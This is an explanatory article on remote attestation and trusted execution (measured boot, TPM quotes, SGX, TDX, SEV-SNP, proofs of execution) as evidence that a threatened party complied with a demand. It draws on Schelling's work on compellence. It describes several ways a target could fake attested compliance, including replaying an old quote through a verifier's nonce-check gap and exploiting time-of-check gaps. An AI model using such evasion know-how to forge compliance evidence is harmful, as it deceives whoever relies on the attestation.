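# Remote attestation and trusted execution as evidence that a demanded action was taken

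## What must be shown before a demand counts as met?

Remote attestation is a procedure by which a computer sends a distant party signed evidence about its own hardware and software. Engineers devised it for ordinary commercial uses. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), a reference document from the internet's main standards body, gives examples such as a bank whose server rejects machines in an unknown state and a manufacturer that releases a machine-learning model only to devices able to keep it secret. Many such schemes rely on a trusted execution environment, a region of a processor that isolates code and data from the rest of the machine, including its operating system.

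The same evidence could also be used to answer a threat. One party, the demander, threatens to harm another, the target, unless the target does something. The target replies with a signed statement from its own hardware as proof that it complied. Either party may be a person, a company, a state or an AI agent. How far the demander should believe the statement depends on what attestation covers and what the demand was.

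### Threats that require an act

In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished deterrence, which uses a threat to keep someone from acting, from compellence, which uses a threat to make someone act. A deterring party can make its threat and wait, indefinitely if the threat works, but a compelling party has to set a deadline, because without one the other side has no reason to act today. The compelling party also has to specify how much action is enough. An order to halt is mostly clear as it stands, while an order to retreat leaves open how far.

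This difference shifts the burden of proof. A demander that makes a deterrent threat watches for a breach and, if it sees none, assumes compliance and does nothing. When the threat is compellent, silence at the deadline looks like refusal, so a target that has complied needs the demander to know that it has.

Schelling thought that compliance with such demands was usually conspicuous, sometimes embarrassingly so. When the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles from Cuba in 1962, it could hardly pretend that it had been about to do so anyway. The United States also had a fairly clear idea of how to verify the removal, though what the Russians might have left behind was still open to dispute. Actions inside a computer are often harder to observe. For example, someone on the other side of a network cannot tell whether a file has been deleted or only hidden.

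Some demands are hard to verify no matter how good the instruments are. Schelling contrasted demands for deeds with demands for results, such as a demand that a government eliminate corruption. The government may try and fail, or succeed by luck without trying, and the two sides can argue about it for years. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960), he wrote that enforcing an agreement requires both someone able to punish and a way to tell whether punishment is due, so even guaranteed punishment would not help if nobody could detect a violation.

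The target must also expect that complying will spare it harm, or the threat won't work. Schelling therefore held that every coercive threat needs an accompanying assurance. In *The Art of Coercion*, a study of bargaining over nuclear weapons programmes, Pauly (2025) argues that weak assurance is a central reason why threats fail. By the counts Pauly collects, American threats have succeeded 18, 29 or 31 percent of the time, depending on the method. Those figures include failures from every cause, so they don't show how many threats failed for lack of proof.

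Iraq in the 1990s is a more direct example. It did much of what was demanded but did not show all of it. By Pauly's account, Iraq destroyed its weapons of mass destruction programme and let inspectors in, but it disclosed only what it thought its opponents already knew, and they never judged this enough. Iraqi leaders came to believe that no amount of compliance would end the sanctions, and Saddam Hussein told advisers that the choice was between sanctions with inspectors and sanctions without them.

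The victims of the 2017 WannaCry attack faced a simpler version of the problem, which Pauly describes in the book's conclusion, *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*. Criminals linked to North Korea targeted 230,000 computers, encrypted users' files and asked for $300 to $600 to restore them. A week later, only about 300 victims had paid, just over 0.1 percent. Victims had no good reason to think paying would bring their files back, and the attackers made little effort to restore them.

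Better evidence of compliance would help in a case like Iraq's but would have done little for WannaCry's victims. A demander who cannot tell compliance from defiance cannot limit punishment to defiance, even if they want to. Good evidence solves that problem, but it does not stop a demander who means to punish anyway or who plans to return with a larger demand.

### Four sample demands

What the target has to prove varies a great deal with the demand. Consider four:

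- Run a given program on given data and hand over the output.
- Pay a sum to a named account.
- Delete a dataset, for instance a stolen customer file.
- Stop an ongoing activity, for instance scanning another company's network for weaknesses.

Running a program and paying a sum both end at a definite point, and each leaves something to inspect, such as an output or a bank balance. Deletion also ends at a definite point, but it leaves only the absence of what was deleted. Stopping has no definite end, because the target could start again tomorrow. Schelling placed demands to stop close to compellence, because the other side has to change its behaviour by some date. He added that if compliance means not resuming an activity, the demander needs a pledge, a hostage or a threat that it can renew.

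### Hashes, signatures, certificates and nonces

Attestation rests on a few pieces of standard cryptography, which a reader can follow without the mathematics underneath.

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, commonly 256 bits. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives an unrelated one. Some files must share a hash, since there are more possible files than hashes, but nobody knows a practical way to find two such files for a sound modern function. If a machine records the hash of a program before running it, that record, called a *measurement*, therefore identifies the program exactly. It does not show what the program does. A demander who receives the correct hash for a deletion tool still needs someone to have read the tool's source code and confirmed that it produces the program with that hash.

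A digital signature uses a pair of related keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. An algorithm computes the signature from the message and the private key, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits that message and no other. A successful check shows that a person or device with access to the private key signed that exact message. It does not show that the message is true, since a machine can sign "I have deleted the file" without having deleted it.

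The check also depends on the public key belonging to the right signer. A certificate is a signed statement that ties a public key to an owner. A chip manufacturer might sign a certificate for an intermediate key, then use that key to sign a certificate for the key inside each chip, forming a certificate chain. Anyone checking a chip's signature follows the chain up to a key they already trust, called a trust anchor. Cryptography cannot establish that the trust anchor deserves trust, so even a valid chain is not useful evidence to someone who distrusts the manufacturer.

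A signature made last year may still pass the check today, so the target could save an honest statement from a time when its machine was in good order and present it later. To prevent this, the checking party sends a fresh random number, called a nonce, which the machine must include in what it signs. If the number matches, the machine signed after the checking party generated the nonce and before the reply arrived, which suits a demand with a deadline. However, Birkholz and colleagues warn that the signed values may be much older than the signature, as when a machine measures its software at start-up and signs the measurement only once a nonce arrives.

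### Who does what in remote attestation

Birkholz and colleagues also supply the standard names for the parties. The *attester*, usually a device, produces *evidence*, a set of claims about itself, such as the measurements of its software. The *verifier* appraises that evidence by comparing the claims with *reference values*, such as the hashes an acceptable system would produce. It also uses statements from an *endorser*, typically the manufacturer, who vouches that the device can measure and sign reliably. The verifier passes its result to the *relying party*, who decides how to act on it.

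In compellence, the target operates the attester, the demander is the relying party, and the chip's manufacturer is normally the endorser. The demander can also be the verifier, since the architecture lets one party hold both roles, or the two sides can agree on an outside service. The source of the reference values needs at least as much care as the choice of verifier. If the target chooses the list of acceptable hashes, it can add its own program to the list, and every later check will then succeed.

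The relying party starts by assuming that the attester does not comply, and drops that assumption only when an authentic result satisfies its policy. This default suits a suspicious demander, but ownership of the device is a problem. Birkholz and colleagues observe that physical possession of a device makes a number of attacks possible, so a verifier may reasonably trust machines on its own premises and distrust the same model in someone else's possession. Organisations often respond by accepting only devices they own. The demander cannot do this, because the machine belongs to the party it has threatened. The evidence therefore depends on the hardware's ability to keep its signing key from its owner.

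Providing evidence can also put the target at risk. Pauly found that targets withhold concessions because they fear what the concessions will reveal, and attestation can reveal a lot about a machine's internal state, including outdated software that an attacker could exploit. A target might refuse to attest for this reason alone, so a refusal is weaker evidence of defiance than it looks.

The demander also uses attestation for an unusual purpose. In most of the architecture's examples, a relying party checks a machine's condition before letting it do something, such as join a network or receive medical records, whereas the demander wants to know whether something has already happened. *An Exploratory Study of Attestation Mechanisms for Trusted Execution Environments* (Ménétrey, Göttel and colleagues, 2022) defines attestation as an operation by which a software environment proves "that a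 specific program is running in specific hardware". That doesn't prove the program completed the demanded action, because it can still crash halfway or receive the wrong file.

### From a running program to a completed act

To get from that definition to "the target did what I demanded", the demander has to establish up to five things, which are easiest to picture as links in a chain:

- Machine: the hardware is genuine, and it is the right machine.
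- Code: that machine loaded the expected program.
- Run: the program ran to the end on the right inputs.
- Effect: the intended change followed outside the machine.
- Exclusivity: no other copy or machine did otherwise.

Certificates and signatures are evidence for the machine link, and hashes are evidence for the code link. Establishing the machine link requires showing both that the chip is genuine and which chip it is. A certificate chain may show only that a real chip from a known maker signed the evidence. Birkholz and colleagues make this point about office networks, where a company wants to admit its own laptops but not every healthy laptop of the same brand.

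A strong link cannot make up for a weak one. If a demander is certain that the right machine ran the right deletion program to completion, but sees only a 60 percent chance that no backup survives, it can be at most 60 percent confident that the data is gone. Some demands do not need every link.

| Demand | Machine | Code | Run | Effect | Exclusivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run a program on data | Any genuine machine | Yes | Yes | No | No |
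| Pay a sum | Not essential | Not essential | Not essential | Yes | Only if someone can reverse the payment |
| Delete a dataset | The machine that holds the data | Yes | Yes | Yes, on the storage | Yes |
| Stop an activity | The machine that carried it on | Yes, for what it runs now | Yes, over a whole period | Yes, if the activity reached outside | Yes |

Running a program is the demand closest to what attestation was built for. The demander can supply both the program and the data, and so know their hashes in advance. Any genuine machine will usually do, the output comes back over the network, and it doesn't matter if the target runs other software elsewhere. The main thing left to show is the run link, where the evidence must tie the output to that program and input.

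Payment is nearly the reverse, because a demander who is owed the money directly can check its own account, and it hardly matters which machine sent the order. Even flawless evidence that the payment software ran to completion would not show whether the bank had rejected the transfer. When the money goes to someone else, the demander needs the bank's or the recipient's records more than it needs attestation from the target's hardware.

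Showing that data was deleted requires all five links. The machine must be the one that held the data, and the erasing program must have finished its work on the right file. The disk must also have changed, but disks often lie outside the trusted boundary, which separates what the attested hardware measures and protects from everything else. Finally, no copies can remain, and the processor cannot measure a backup drive that nobody has plugged in. The dispute over missiles left behind in Cuba raised the same problem, but copies of data are much easier to hide than missiles.

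For a demand to stop, the run link must cover a period, because the demander needs evidence about more than one completed job. A single quote, the hardware's signed statement of measurements, describes a machine around one moment, and network scanning might resume a minute later. Schelling noted that some activities are hard to observe or attribute. The party told to stop can also rent another server and continue scanning from there.

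## What do measured boot and enclave attestation establish?

Measured boot and enclave attestation both produce evidence for the code link, the claim that a machine loaded the program the demander expected. Measured boot records the software a computer loads from the moment it starts. Enclave attestation covers only what goes into one isolated part of the machine, so the demander has much less to check.

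### Measured boot, stage by stage

A computer starts in stages. Firmware on the motherboard runs first and loads the bootloader, which loads the kernel, the core of the operating system. Under measured boot, each stage hashes the next one before handing over control and sends the hash, or measurement, to a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that stores keys and measurements.

The TPM stores measurements in platform configuration registers (PCRs). Software can't write a value of its choice into one of these registers. It can only *extend* the register, which means that the TPM joins the new measurement to the old value, hashes the two together and stores the result:

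new value = H(old value ‖ measurement)

Here H is the hash function, and ‖ means concatenation. Arthur and Challener explain in *Platform Configuration Registers*, a chapter of their TPM handbook, that the hash is one-way, so nobody can remove a measurement once it has been added.

Take three stages, with measurements m₁ for the firmware, m₂ for the bootloader and m₃ for the kernel. The register starts at R₀, a string of zeros, and then takes these values:

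- R₁ = H(R₀ ‖ m₁)
- R₂ = H(R₁ ‖ m₂)
- R₃ = H(R₂ ‖ m₃)

R₃ depends on all three measurements and their order. If the first two were swapped, the register would hold H(H(R₀ ‖ m₂) ‖ m₁) after two steps instead of H(H(R₀ ‖ m₁) ‖ m₂). The inputs to the outer hash differ, so the two values could match only if two different inputs had the same hash. Finding such a collision is impractical for a sound hash function.

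Suppose the target has swapped in a malicious bootloader with the hash m₂′. The firmware measures it before running it, so the register holds R₂′ = H(R₁ ‖ m₂′). The malicious code then controls the machine and can send the TPM any further measurement x. To escape notice, it must make the register end at R₃, the value the demander expects, so x must satisfy H(R₂′ ‖ x) = H(R₂ ‖ m₃). Because R₂′ differs from R₂, this too would require a collision. A longer series of measurements doesn't help, since the last one would have to start from R₂, and getting from R₂′ to R₂ is just as hard.

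The malicious bootloader can still misreport everything that loads after it. For example, it can load an altered kernel and send the TPM the hash of the genuine one. The TPM cannot inspect the computer's memory, so it records whatever hash it receives. The demander is protected because an earlier stage, which the bootloader did not control, had already recorded the bootloader's own hash in the register. The demander can therefore trust an entry only as far as they can trust the stages that ran before it.

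Nothing measures the first code to run. *Attestation in Trusted Computing* (Lee-Thorp, 2010), a technical report on how well attestation served its intended uses, notes that the design assumes nobody can alter this code, although manufacturers typically keep it in rewritable memory. Some processors work around this with a dynamic root of trust, in which the hardware begins a new chain of measurements after the machine has started.

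Real PCs spread their measurements over several registers. *PCR Boot Events*, part of the documentation for the network security program strongSwan, lists register 0 for the firmware, register 4 for the bootloader's code, and registers 8 to 15 for the operating system. Restarting the machine resets these registers, but the firmware then measures everything again. The document reserves registers 16 and 23 for debugging and applications. Software can reset these two without a restart, so a demander should not rely on them for a permanent record.

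### The event log and the quote

A register holds a single hash, which can't be interpreted without knowing what went into it. The machine therefore keeps an event log, an ordered list of every measurement, in ordinary memory. The log needs no protection of its own, because the verifier can detect whether the target has deleted or changed a line. Lee-Thorp describes how the verifier replays the log by running the listed hashes through the extend calculation and comparing the results with the register values that the TPM signed. If they match, the log lists exactly the hashes that software reported to the TPM, and the verifier can start working out which program each hash stands for.

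To produce a quote, the TPM hashes the selected registers together and signs the result along with a short piece of data from the caller, which holds the nonce. *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (Sokolov, 2026) gives a small example using a TPM emulated in software. Registers 1 to 3 held measurements of stand-ins for firmware, a bootloader and a kernel, and register 4 held a hash of the recorded outcome of an automated agent's action. The quote covered a hash of all four registers joined together. When Sokolov substituted a different outcome, register 4 and the combined hash changed, and the verifier rejected the quote.

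The demander also needs to know that the signing key is inside a real TPM. The manufacturer installs an endorsement key in each chip, and a certificate authority can use it to confirm that the attestation key, which signs quotes, belongs to the same chip. Without this step, the target could generate a key pair on any computer and sign any register values it chose.

Measured boot records what software starts but doesn't block any of it. Secure boot, which is easily confused with it, keeps a tampered system from starting (Ménétrey, Göttel and colleagues, 2022, *Attestation Mechanisms for Trusted Execution Environments Demystified*). Each stage checks the next one's digital signature and refuses to run it if the check fails. Measured boot's record is more useful to a demander, because secure boot by itself sends nothing to a distant party, and the target can often switch secure boot off or add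 its own signing keys. On current PCs the firmware records the secure boot settings in register 7, so a quote can reveal that the owner has changed them.

### Linux IMA and what it misses

Boot measurements stop once the kernel is running, and Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) takes over. In the design that Lee-Thorp examines, the system hashes each program, library and kernel module when it loads, then extends a TPM register with the hash. A demander who wants to know whether a certain deletion tool ever ran on the target's machine could look for the tool's hash in IMA's log.

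The IMA log has gaps. IMA measures a script and the interpreter that runs it, but not the extra code the script may load. Configuration files are harder to measure than programs because the operating system can't determine which ones matter to a given program. Data arriving over a network has no expected hash.

IMA skips a file that it has already measured, unless the file may have changed. If the target ran the deletion tool last week and has not restarted since, running it again today adds nothing to the log. IMA doesn't record when a program exits, so the log doesn't show what is running now. IMA adds a program's hash before the program starts, so the entry stays even if the program then fails to run. Finding the tool's hash in the log is therefore evidence of little more than the machine having loaded the tool at least once since it last restarted.

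### Enclaves and confidential virtual machines

Lee-Thorp argues that a verifier who receives a full boot log would have to judge every component in the chain, since any of them might interfere with the program being checked, and that the order of events becomes unpredictable after start-up. A trusted execution environment leaves fewer components to judge because the processor isolates the program from most other software.

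An enclave protects a single program. The best-known version is Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), which reached the market in 2015. As the operating system loads a program into an SGX enclave, the processor hashes the program's initial code and data and their layout in memory to produce the *launch measurement*. If the operating system alters a single byte while loading the program, the launch measurement changes.

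A confidential virtual machine protects a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's SEV-SNP both measure the virtual machine's memory at launch. The memory often holds little more than virtual firmware then, so the firmware must measure the kernel and programs that load later, in effect repeating measured boot inside the protected region. TDX provides four registers for these later measurements, which software can extend as it would a TPM's. SEV-SNP has no such registers, so cloud operators commonly add a TPM simulated in software.

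On SGX, as Ménétrey and colleagues describe, the verifier sends a nonce to the program in the enclave. The program obtains a report containing its launch measurement, in a form that only another enclave on the same processor can check. It passes the report to the *quoting enclave*, supplied by Intel, which checks the report and signs it with a key tied to the device. The program sends the resulting quote back to the verifier, who follows a certificate chain up to Intel. On AMD's processors, a separate security processor signs instead, and the chain ends at AMD.

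Intel originally had each chip sign as an anonymous member of a group, under a scheme called EPID. A verifier learned that a genuine Intel processor had signed, but not which one. Intel shut down the service that checked these signatures on 2 April 2025, and its more recent products support only a replacement called DCAP, which lets verifiers run their own checking service. Under DCAP each platform has its own certificate, which helps a demander who needs evidence about a particular machine, as with a demand for deletion.

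A quote also includes the version of the processor's security-critical firmware. When Intel fixes a flaw in this firmware, it starts a process, described in its *Trusted Computing Base Recovery Attestation*, in which machine owners install the new components and relying parties use attestation to see who has done so. A demander who ignores the version numbers may accept a quote from a machine with a known vulnerability. Checking them takes little effort, but a target whose machine is outdated may then be unable to prove its compliance by the deadline.

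### Binding a program's own data to a quote

If a quote covered only code, the demander couldn't tell whether later messages came from that code. Haldar, Chandra and Franz (2004) warn in *Semantic Remote Attestation* that a machine could attest using one program and then communicate using another. Quote formats therefore include a field that the program fills in. On SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP, the field holds 64 bytes, enough for a hash of any data.

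Suppose the demander sends a nonce. The program in the enclave generates a key pair, keeps the private key in protected memory, and puts a hash of the public key and the nonce in a field of the attestation report. The hardware signs this field together with the launch measurement. The demander can then conclude that the measured program supplied the public key after the nonce was sent. Any later message that verifies under that key comes from the same program, as long as the program never releases the private key. A program can bind a result, such as the output of a demanded computation, in the same way by putting its hash in the field.

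The hardware signs whatever the program puts in the field, true or not, so the demander must know from the code under what conditions the program writes a given value there. In a confidential virtual machine, the demander must also know which program wrote the value, because the launch measurement applies to the virtual machine as a whole.

### How the main products differ

The comparison also covers three systems besides SGX and TDX. SEV-SNP is AMD's counterpart to TDX. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers Nitro Enclaves, isolated virtual machines that a customer splits off from a rented server. Nvidia's recent data-centre GPUs, the chips that run most AI models, can sign a report about themselves.

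| Product | What the signed measurements cover | Field for other data | Whom the demander must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | One program's initial code, data and layout | 64 bytes | Intel and the program's authors |
| Intel TDX | A virtual machine's initial memory, plus registers for later software | 64 bytes | Intel and all privileged software in the virtual machine |
| AMD SEV-SNP | A virtual machine's initial memory | 64 bytes | AMD and all privileged software in the virtual machine |
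| AWS Nitro Enclaves | The enclave's image, including its kernel and application | Separate fields for a nonce, a public key and other data | AWS, which designs and runs the hardware, and the image's authors |
| Nvidia GPU | The GPU's firmware and configuration | A 32-byte nonce | Nvidia and the software that sends the GPU its work |

Who administers the virtual machine matters more in compellence than in most uses of these products, because the administrator is usually the target. *Intel TDX Deep Dive* (Fuhry, 2024) lists what could access the confidential data under each of the two Intel designs. Under TDX, the list includes the virtual machine's operating system and its administrator, while under SGX it is limited to the enclave. A hospital that rents a cloud server is its own administrator, so the administrator's access under TDX does it no harm. A target, however, could start an approved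 virtual machine, log in and change the software without changing the launch measurement. The demander should therefore insist on an image that allows no logins and runs only the software in question.

Nitro shifts the trust to AWS. The target rents the machine and never has physical access to it, which removes many ways of tampering with the evidence. But AWS makes the hardware, runs it and signs the attestation, so a demander who suspects AWS of favouring its customer has no independent party to confirm it.

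A GPU's report shows that it is genuine Nvidia hardware with acceptable firmware, but not which AI model is on it or what calculations it performed. For those, the demander has to rely on the confidential virtual machine that controls the GPU, which provides its own attestation. The virtual machine and the GPU also need a protected connection. Intel's Xeon 6 server processors support one such connection, TDX Connect, which Microsoft has committed to offering in its cloud.

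Intel is phasing out SGX, which has the narrower boundary of its two designs. It announced the decision on 9 October 2026, having previously had no plans to drop SGX from its server processors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*. Diamond Rapids, an upcoming generation of server chips, will be the last to include SGX. Intel will concentrate on TDX and support existing SGX machines into the early 2030s. LeMagIT's *Processeurs : Intel annonce la fin de son chiffrement historique* (2026) describes the decision as an implicit admission that AMD's approach of protecting whole virtual machines suited cloud companies better.

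A demander who can choose the evidence can still ask for an SGX quote for some years. After that, attestation from new Intel hardware will cover a confidential virtual machine with an operating system inside the trusted boundary, so the demander will have to read more code before the launch measurement is much use as evidence. On current machines an SGX enclave signs TDX quotes, so Intel will have to keep that component or replace it.

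### A formal model of attested execution

Product manuals describe how each system works but not what all of them have in common. Pass, Shi and Tramèr, in *Formal Abstractions for Attested Execution Secure Processors* (2017), set out to define it mathematically. They model every secure processor in the world as one ideal service, G_att, which holds a manufacturer's signing key *msk* and publishes the matching public key *mpk*. A machine on the manufacturer's register can ask the service to do two things:

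- Install: load a program *prog*. The service assigns this copy a random identifier *eid* and gives it an empty memory.
- Resume: run the copy on an input *inp*. The service computes an output *outp*, updates the copy's memory, and returns the output with a signature.

The signature is

σ = Sig_msk(idx, eid, prog, outp)

where *idx* labels the session. Anyone with *mpk* can check that this copy of this program produced this output. That is a stronger statement than a basic quote makes. A quote identifies the code that the machine loaded, whereas σ exists only once a call to the program has returned an output. Real programs can approximate σ by hashing their output into the quote's data field.

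The signature doesn't cover the program's input. If the demander's program adds up a column of figures and returns the total, σ covers the total but not the figures the target entered. For the signature to cover the input, the program has to include the input, or a hash of it, in its output. The copy's memory also carries over between calls, so an output can depend on earlier inputs that the demander never saw.

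The target decides when to call resume and whether to pass on the output, so it could run a program several times and show the demander only the output it prefers. The random identifier helps a little because it distinguishes one copy from another, but the target can install as many copies as it likes. To prevent this, the program has to give the same answer every time or refuse to run twice, and the demander has to stop the target from starting over with a new copy.

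Pass and colleagues also proved some limits that they found surprising. Because all sessions share one manufacturer key, an attestation made for one purpose remains valid everywhere else. If a party without a secure processor receives an attestation, it can show it to outsiders as proof that someone with such a processor took part. Anonymous signatures hide which machine took part but still reveal that one did. In compellence, a target who proves compliance may therefore also give the demander lasting proof that it gave in. Schelling noted that visible compliance can be embarrassing, and a target that would have complied quietly may refuse if doing so leaves a record. The problem goes away if attestations are anonymous and the demander also has a secure processor, since the demander could then have made the attestation itself.

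Another result is that *fair* computation, in which either both parties get the output or neither does, is not possible for every function unless both parties have secure processors with trusted clocks. If only one party has such a processor, they can still toss a coin fairly. A target that wants to swap its proof for a signed promise to drop the threat therefore cannot assume that a secure processor on its side alone will stop the demander from taking the proof and withholding the promise.

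Pass and colleagues do not claim that any real processor meets their definition, and their theorems assume an attacker who stays within the limits the processor's designers had in mind. *A Formal Foundation for Secure Remote Execution of Enclaves* (Subramanyan, Sinha and colleagues, 2017) comes closer to real designs, with computer-checked proofs that SGX and an academic processor called Sanctum implement an idealised enclave platform, again for stated kinds of attacker. Such proofs concern a model of the design, so they do not rule out a flaw in the physical chip or an owner who extracts its key and forges quotes.

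### What a correct hash leaves open

The correct hash identifies the code but doesn't show what it does, even if the chip is flawless, the keys are safe and the quote is fresh. Haldar and colleagues' main complaint about attestation is that relying parties therefore end up trusting a program to behave because its vendor says it will.

A demander who reads the source code instead must still connect it to the hash. This is difficult because the hash is of the compiled program, and compiling the same source twice often gives two different files. Compilers may include the build time or a folder name in the file, which changes the hash. Developers can remove such variations to make a *reproducible build*, in which anyone who compiles the source gets the identical file. Otherwise, the demander has to trust whoever compiled the program. If the target agrees, the simplest solution is for the demander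 to compile the program and send the target the file.

People who read the source can still miss bugs. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, contained the Heartbleed bug for about two years before anyone reported it in 2014. The bug let outsiders read parts of a server's memory. An attested server would have shown the same correct hash before, during and after such an attack. Other bugs let an attacker change what a running program does after the machine has measured it.

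Even if a program has no bugs, its measurement may not show what inputs it was given. Lee-Thorp gives the example of two copies of a remote-login program, one started with a normal configuration file and the other with a malicious one. A relying party can't tell from the measurements which copy it is talking to. Similarly, a deletion tool that takes a file name as input has the same hash whether the target points it at the stolen customer data or at an empty folder. The demander can fix this by writing the file's name and expected hash into the program, so that they become part of the measurement, or by having the program put them in the quote's data field.

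Updates make it hard to maintain a list of approved hashes for ordinary computers. Haldar and colleagues point out that users may install any subset of the available patches, so the number of possible versions grows exponentially. Twenty independent patches give 2²⁰ combinations, just over a million, before counting the order of installation. A bank that admits thousands of customers' laptops has to handle this variety, but a demander who makes one demand of one target can largely avoid it by naming a single small program and accepting no other.

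### Attesting to behaviour

Haldar and colleagues proposed *semantic attestation* to certify a program's behaviour directly. Their design runs the program in a virtual machine like Java's, which executes code written in a portable language and is different from a confidential virtual machine. It can analyse the program before running it and monitor everything the program does as it runs. When a remote party asks whether the program has some property, the virtual machine returns a signed answer.

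The property might be that the program cannot open arbitrary network connections, or that its inputs fall within a certain range. The remote party can also send its own analysis code for the virtual machine to run. Haldar and colleagues built a prototype and tested it with a simple peer-to-peer network and a system that distributes computing jobs to volunteers' machines. In both, participants could specify what they required of each other's software without requiring identical copies. Patched versions also pass if they have the required property.

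Under this proposal, the demander still has to trust the virtual machine and everything beneath it, which Haldar and colleagues attest to with ordinary hashes. Someone must therefore still read the virtual machine's code, which is likely to be far longer than a deletion tool's. The approach is much more useful when one trusted virtual machine runs many programs than when there is only one program to check.

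In a 2005 blog post about *Semantic Remote Attestation*, Bechtold also objected that it was unclear whether the virtual machine could supply every kind of information a remote party might need, and that the method worked only for Java and similar languages, whose compiled programs keep enough of their structure to analyse. Five years later Lee-Thorp found that such virtual machines could prove few properties of a program other than that it obeyed the rules of its language. Some difficulty is to be expected, because by Rice's theorem no procedure can decide every question about what programs will do. Analysts can still prove particular properties of particular programs, and a monitor can stop a program that is about to break a rule.

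In a related idea, property-based attestation, an outside expert certifies that a software configuration has a certain property. The target then proves that it runs some certified configuration and can keep the details private. Lee-Thorp doubted that this would work in practice, because the certifier takes on cost and liability for little benefit and the smallest change to the software voids the certificate. Certifying components separately doesn't solve the problem, because many weaknesses arise only when components are combined. One later version removed the certifier and had the two sides agree in advance on a list of acceptable configurations, which again requires a list of hashes. A dishonest verifier could also learn exactly what the target is running by using a list with only one real configuration on it.

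Of the four sample demands, attestation would help most with the demand to stop. A target that scans networks could run its software under a monitor that blocks outgoing connections, and prove this without revealing the software, though the proof would cover only programs under that monitor. For deletion, the monitor could confirm that a program asked the operating system to delete a file and that the operating system reported success, but not what happened on the disk. For payment, the monitor could confirm only that the program sent an order. Attestation would add little to a demand to run a program, because the demander already chooses the code.

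### The nonce-freshness gap in Project Veraison

Attestation can also fail because the verifier checks only part of the evidence. Project Veraison is an open-source verifier that follows the standard attestation architecture of Birkholz and colleagues. It sends each machine a nonce, appraises the quote that comes back and issues a signed result, marked "affirming" if the evidence passes and "contraindicated" if it fails. In June 2026 Sokolov found that one of its two schemes for TPM quotes did not check the nonce in the quote. It checked only the signature and whether the register values matched the expected ones, and an old quote can pass both checks as easily as a new one.

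Veraison copied the current session's nonce from its own records into its signed result without comparing it with anything. This omission was hard to notice from outside because the nonce's presence looked like proof of a fresh quote.

To confirm the problem, Sokolov produced a valid quote on the emulated TPM and wrote a fix consisting of one line of code to extract the nonce from the quote and a rule to compare it with the session's nonce. With the fix, Veraison accepted the quote in the session it was made for and rejected the same bytes in a new session, where the original scheme would have accepted them. Reading the source code showed the same omission in the project's other TPM scheme, but three schemes for other hardware, including SEV-SNP, did compare the nonces. Using an emulated TPM does little to weaken this finding, because the mistake was in the verifier's software and a physical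 chip would have produced quotes of the same form.

A target already has every quote its own machine has produced, so it can replay one without having to intercept it, as an outsider would. Under the unpatched scheme, the target could have saved a quote, replaced the approved software, and then submitted the old quote to get a signed "affirming" result.

Sokolov reported the gap to the project on 28 June 2026. On 10 July, a contributor proposed a change that extracts the nonce and adds tests for replayed quotes, and a maintainer approved it. The change did not include the rule that compares the two nonces, so anyone using these schemes should check that their own policy includes it. Sokolov describes the affected code as a reference scheme and did not show that any commercial service had the same fault. A demander who receives the quote itself, not just the verifier's result, can compare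 the nonces directly.

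## Does attestation show that the code ran to the end?

Suppose the demander sends the target a program and a data file, and threatens harm unless the target returns the program's output by Friday. The target sends back an output and a fresh quote with the correct launch measurement. The quote is good evidence that a genuine processor loaded the program. But attestation alone does not guarantee that the measured software ever runs, that a run finishes or that an output is authentic (De Oliveira Nunes, Eldefrawy and colleagues, 2019, *A Verified Architecture for Proofs of Execution on Remote Devices*).

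If the job is small and the program always gives the same output for the same input, the demander can run it too and compare the outputs. The demander needs other evidence if the job is too large to repeat, if the data has to stay with the target, or if the program reads something only the target's machine can reach, such as a sensor.

### Time of check and time of use

A measurement describes the code present when the measurement is taken, and different code may run before or after. Security engineers call this the gap between time of check and time of use. The target can exploit it by having the machine measure the approved program and then run an altered one, or by running the altered program first and restoring the approved one before requesting the measurement. Enclaves narrow the gap because the operating system can't rewrite their memory after launch, but simpler devices lack this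 protection.

*Towards Remotely Verifiable Software Integrity in Resource-Constrained IoT Devices* (De Oliveira Nunes, Jakkamsetti and colleagues, 2024) describes a partial remedy called RATA. It adds hardware that detects any change to program memory. If the memory has changed since the last attestation, the hardware stores the verifier's current challenge, a random number, where no software can overwrite it. The verifier knows when it issued each challenge, so it can work out between which two attestations the code last changed. RATA can show that the right program stayed in place all week, but it can't show that the program ran.

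### Proofs of execution

De Oliveira Nunes, Eldefrawy and colleagues designed an architecture, first called VAPE and later APEX, to close the remaining gap. It is for microcontrollers, the cheap chips with a few kilobytes of memory that run sensors and pumps, and it assumes that an attacker controls all the software on the device.

APEX uses two areas of memory. The executable region (ER) holds the program, and the output region (OR) holds whatever the program produces. A small hardware monitor beside the processor controls a single bit called EXEC, which software can read but not write. The scheme has four algorithms:

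- XRequest: the verifier names a program S, sets the boundaries of both regions and sends a random challenge.
- XAtomicExec: the device runs the code in ER from its first instruction to its last without interruption, and the code writes its output to OR.
- XProve: the device computes a proof from the contents of both regions, the challenge and EXEC.
- XVerify: the verifier computes the value that a proper run would have given and compares it with the proof.

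The proof is

H = HMAC(KDF(K, Chal), ER, OR, METADATA)

HMAC is a keyed hash, which only someone with the key can compute. KDF derives a one-time key from the device's secret key K and the challenge. METADATA holds the challenge, the region boundaries, and EXEC. To check H, the verifier recomputes it using its own copy of S, the output it received, and EXEC set to 1.

EXEC starts at 0 and changes to 1 only when the processor reaches the first instruction in ER. The monitor resets it to 0 if any of the following happens:

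- The processor leaves ER before the last instruction, or enters it anywhere but the first.
- An interrupt or a restart occurs during the run.
- Direct memory access, by which other hardware reads and writes memory without the processor, is active during the run.
- Anything changes ER or METADATA between the start of the run and the proof, or anything but the program writes to OR.

Once EXEC is reset to 0, only a new run from the first instruction can set it to 1 again. If the target runs an altered program and then restores the approved one, restoring it changes ER and resets EXEC. Editing the output after the run also resets EXEC. The target can't use an honest run from Monday to answer Tuesday's challenge, because the device has to write the new challenge into METADATA, which resets EXEC.

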